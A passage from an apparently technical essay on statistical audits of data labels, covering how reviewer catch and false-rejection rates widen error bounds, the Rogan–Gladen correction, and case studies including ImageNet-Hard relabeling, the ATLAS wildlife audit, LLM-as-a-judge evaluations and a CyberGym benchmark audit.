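Uncertainty about the catch rate, c, raises the limit on e again. To be 95% confident overall, an organisation can allow a 2.5% risk that its estimate of c is too high and another 2.5% risk that the audit found no errors only by chance. With that 2.5% risk, 300 clean items limit e × c to 1.2%. If the catch rate comes from 21 catches out of 30, its lower limit is 51%, so the limit on e is 1.2%/0.51, or about 2.4%.

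A better sampling method cannot avoid most of this reviewing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when a pool of N₀ excluded items contains no relevant ones, any valid audit that reliably rules out m or more relevant items must examine a number of items roughly proportional to N₀/m. Random sampling at 95% confidence takes about 3N₀/m items. Ruling out 60 or more bad labels among 20,000 therefore takes about 3 × 20,000/60 = 1,000 items, which is the 5% sample in the main example. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, the sample must grow to about 1,430.

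An audit in which reviewers reject nothing can also be a warning sign. Reviewers who normally reject 2% of correct labels have only a 0.2% chance of rejecting none in 300. If they reject none, they may have worked less carefully than they did in the test, and the measured catch rate may not apply. The audit is less suspicious if reviewers did reject some labels and investigators overturned all of those rejections.

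The chance that a batch is clean after passing an audit depends on how likely the problem was beforehand as well as on the detection guarantee, so a guarantee of 88.2% does not mean that a passing batch has an 88.2% chance of being clean. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone had put 60 bad labels into the batch and a 90% chance that it had none. After an audit with no confirmed errors, the chance of contamination falls to 0.5% with perfect reviewers, 1.3% with a catch rate of 0.7 and 4.2% with a catch rate of 0.31. Sergeant gives the same calculation for the probability that a herd is free of disease.

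### Correcting the measured error rate

Many spot-checks aim to estimate the error rate, not just to find one bad label. The corrected error rate is again e = (R − f) / (c − f), where R is the share of labels that reviewers reject. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease, and explained how to correct it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

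Guo's study of image labels shows how much the correction can change a result. Guo wanted to know whether image collections built from classifiers' failures contain many wrong labels, since a classifier also appears to fail when the label is wrong. About half of the ImageNet-Hard collection comes from ImageNet, which people have relabeled, and 32% of those images had no correct label. The other images, mostly sketches and photographs from a collection called ObjectNet, had no second set of labels, so a volunteer judged 200 of them and 200 from ImageNet-A, another collection of images that a classifier had got wrong. The volunteer saw no AI verdicts.

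Since the volunteer had caught ten of 14 known errors and made no false rejections, the correction divides each observed rate by 10/14:

| Images | Judged wrong (95% interval) | Corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 10% (5–16%) | 14% (7–25%) |
| ImageNet-Hard, images from other sources | 41% (33–48%) | 57% (40–90%) |

For the second group, the correction raised the estimate by 16 points and made the interval more than three times as wide. The original interval was narrow because it didn't account for the volunteer's mistakes. The corrected interval does, but it is so wide that anywhere from a minority to nearly all of the labels could be wrong.

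We can see where the extra width comes from with an approximation that Sergeant gives. If an organisation reviews n labels and measures c on m₁ planted errors and f on m₀ correct gold items, the variance of the corrected error rate is roughly

[R(1 − R)/n + e²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − e)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)².

For Guo's 143 images and 14 known errors, this gives a margin of about ±22 points. The margin is only a rough guide with so few known errors, and Guo's own interval, from a different method, is lopsided. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 14 known errors. Judging an unlimited number of images would reduce the margin only to about ±19 points, while using 81 known errors would reduce it to about ±14. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, likewise argue that more judgements from an AI judge cannot remove the uncertainty about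 its own error rates.

The correction also doesn't account for labels on which the reviewer gave no verdict. The volunteer marked 57 of the 200 images from other sources as unclear. Before correcting for missed errors, the error rate is 29% if all of those labels are counted as correct and 57% if they are all counted as wrong.

### When the correction fails

The catch rate must be measured on labels like the ones under review. Guo's known errors were on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the volunteer may have caught a different share on sketches. The corrected error rate for the ObjectNet images alone is 92%, which seems implausibly high. ObjectNet's labels record what was photographed, so the volunteer may have rejected some correct labels because the objects were hard to recognise.

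Guo tested this assumption better, using two AI judges. Their combined verdict was known to be imperfect, so Guo measured its error rates on several sets of ImageNet images and used each set's rates to correct the judges' results on a sample from ImageNet-Hard. The sample's true error rate was 32.4%. Correcting with the rates from random ImageNet images gave exactly 32.4%, but using those from two sets of images that classifiers had failed on gave 5.8% and 14.1%. On ImageNet-A, the judges caught only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer had judged wrong, compared with 68% of the errors on ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on.

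The correction is also unreliable if reviewers reject wrong labels only slightly more often than correct ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can then widen sharply. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, c was about 67% and f about 33%, so dividing by c − f would roughly triple any sampling error in R. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a measurement equally likely to be positive for true cases and for others carries no information about how common true cases are.

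With few gold items, the correction can give impossible or inconclusive results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend products or films that are not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction cut the difference between two versions of a test from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. With only 48 checked items per version, the interval for the corrected difference included zero, so the result did not establish that the versions differed.

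In label review, the false rejection rate, f, matters most when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers reject 2.5% of labels and have a catch rate of 70%. The corrected error rate is 0.7% if f is 2%, 2.2% if f is 1%, and negative if f is 3%. Even 500 correct gold items would not reliably distinguish between these cases. Having experts examine every rejected label is usually better, because the confirmed error rate can then be divided by the catch rate without knowing f. If the experts confirm errors in 0.7% of all the labels the reviewers checked, the estimate is 0.7%/0.7, or 1%.

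### Do label audits allow for reviewer error?

Some recent research has made sampling for label audits much more efficient, but it still treats the reviewers' answers as correct. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 labels of wildlife in Kenya, the kind that can determine conservation payments to landowners. Their method, ATLAS, predicts which groups of labels are most uncertain and sends experts more labels from those groups. It also lets the auditor stop at any point without invalidating the result.

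ATLAS needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence, while a standard formula for random samples required 4,154. But the guarantee assumes the experts' labels are correct. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that anyone using the method on new data must account for expert error if the verified labels are not definitive.

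Suppose an audit like this estimated that 13% of labels were wrong, give or take two points, but the experts had missed 30% of the errors and rejected no correct labels. The true error rate would be about 19%, well outside the interval. Checking more labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Wildlife experts may miss far fewer errors, but the method does not measure their miss rate.

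A single average catch rate would not be enough to correct every result from these audits. Landowners' payments can depend on species diversity, and labeling a cow as a lion inflates diversity much more than confusing two common animals. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after the experts' corrections. If the experts had missed a few cows labeled as lions, 4.94 would still be too high, so a planted-error test for these audits should measure the catch rate for such mistakes separately.

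Other audits also assume that human labels are correct. In the labeling experiments of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), an AI label counts as an error if it disagrees with the human label, and the human label then replaces it. The guarantee therefore applies to the rate of disagreement with people, which equals the true error rate only if the people are right. Choi and colleagues treat human labels as correct in their main analysis and extend it to imperfect reviewers in an appendix.

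The human labels that researchers use to measure an AI judge's mistakes can have the same weakness. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the human labeling form showed the AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased the labels towards that verdict. If so, the judge would look more accurate than it was, and the correction for its mistakes would be too small.

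*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) makes a more careful claim about its audit. Language models had labeled the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark for AI, for inconsistencies in the task materials, and two rounds of labeling agreed on 1,400 labels. Human reviewers checked 90 of these in a blind review and changed two. Weighted for how the sample was drawn, the estimated error rate was 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The paper does not call this an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some, and it says the estimate excludes mistakes in the human judgements. If the reviewers had caught only 70% of the wrong labels they saw, the estimate would rise to about 17.
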